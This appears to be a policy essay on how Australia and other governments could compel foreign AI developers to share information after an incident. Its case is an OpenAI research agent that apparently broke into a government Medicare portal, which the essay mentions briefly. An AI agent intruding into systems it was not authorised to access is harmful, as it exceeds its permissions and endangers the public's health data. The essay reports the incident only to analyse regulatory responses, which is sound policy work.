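A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The committee had no practical way to make Altman travel from California. Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. He also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. The case therefore does not support relying on penalties alone, because a company that feared a large fine might have kept quiet and never been found out.

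On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't report incidents quickly or don't allow independent checks of their models. One recommendation is to consider making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Another is to explore legal protection for companies that report early, which might make them less afraid of being found out. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date.

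The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable because, he says, it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The arithmetic above partly supports his view of fines. But an Australian court would still need the executive to be in Australia, or the United States to agree to extradition.

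### What a government can use against a foreign company

The obvious place to send a demand to a foreign company is its local office. Courts can fine a subsidiary and question its staff, though those staff may have no access to the research logs. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, who must supply certain documents and cooperate with the AI Office. This gives the Commission a contact in Europe, but the representative can't hand over information that the provider withholds.

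Officials can physically enter a data centre in their own country. Australian agencies want frontier companies to train models in the country partly because they think it would bring "access and influence". But a company decides what to run there, and can keep its riskiest research in its home country. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Australian inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to attract this training. A government that has made concessions to win a data centre may be reluctant to threaten its owner.

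Loss of market access is a stronger threat. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that companies wanting to operate in Australia should have to follow its rules. If a country supplied 2% of OpenAI's revenue, losing that market would cost the company nearly $4 million a day, about four times the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for failing to report.

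Blocking a service can make a foreign company comply, as Brazil has shown. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked the social network X, which had defied court orders and had no legal representative in the country. X appointed a representative, paid its fines and was back in October. But five or six weeks is a long time in an emergency, and millions of Brazilians lost the service. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would also not stop a research agent in the United States from visiting Australian websites. The US government might also retaliate, since it has already criticised Australia's rules for technology companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

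Australia could instead ask the American government for help. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one country's authorities collect evidence for another's criminal case. An American presidential review in 2013 found that requests took about ten months on average. The Australian police also had not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare break-in, so they had no case to support a request.

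The US CLOUD Act of 2018 offers a faster route. It lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American technology companies, and Australia's agreement took effect in January 2024. If an Australian criminal had used ChatGPT to attack Medicare, the police could have ordered OpenAI to hand over that person's conversations. But the orders must concern serious crime and can't target American people or companies, so they are of little use when the suspected source of an attack is OpenAI's own agent.

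Chinese developers are harder to compel because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A developer that obeyed a foreign demand could therefore be punished at home. Fines won't remove that conflict, though a foreign government could still keep the developer's products out of its market.

Safety institutes can move faster than courts because their staff already know each other. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests giving the international network of institutes a formal role in crises, with rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries. It also wants governments to have powers to request data quickly on reasonable grounds. The institutes mostly can't compel a company, and their agreements with developers may stop them from sharing what they know.

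The most promising arrangement would combine these ideas. Australia's institute would call its American counterpart, and an American agency with the power to demand information would put Australia's question to OpenAI that day. Congress would have to let the agency act for an ally and share the answer. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate outside the United States, but it doesn't mention requests from foreign governments. American officials could also refuse a request, so Australia would still need its own reporting duty and penalties.

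### When there is no company to ask

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no logs from the copies other people run and can't switch those copies off. The developer may also be a university group or a company that has since closed.

The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a programmatic interface, hosted service or "similar mechanism", so a company that only publishes a model's weights seems to fall outside it. The FRONTIER Act covers such developers, but they can't report incidents they haven't heard about. An emergency order under that bill would normally extend to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

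Officials can, however, download these models' weights and test them without asking anyone, though the attacker may have altered their own copy. The developer can still help by supplying its test results and explaining how it trained the model.

Officials need to question companies other than the developer to find out who is running the model. The victim may have recorded the address of the attacking machine, and a cloud company could match that address to a customer, preserve the machine's contents and switch it off. An information power should therefore cover cloud companies as well as developers, with penalties for either if they don't comply.
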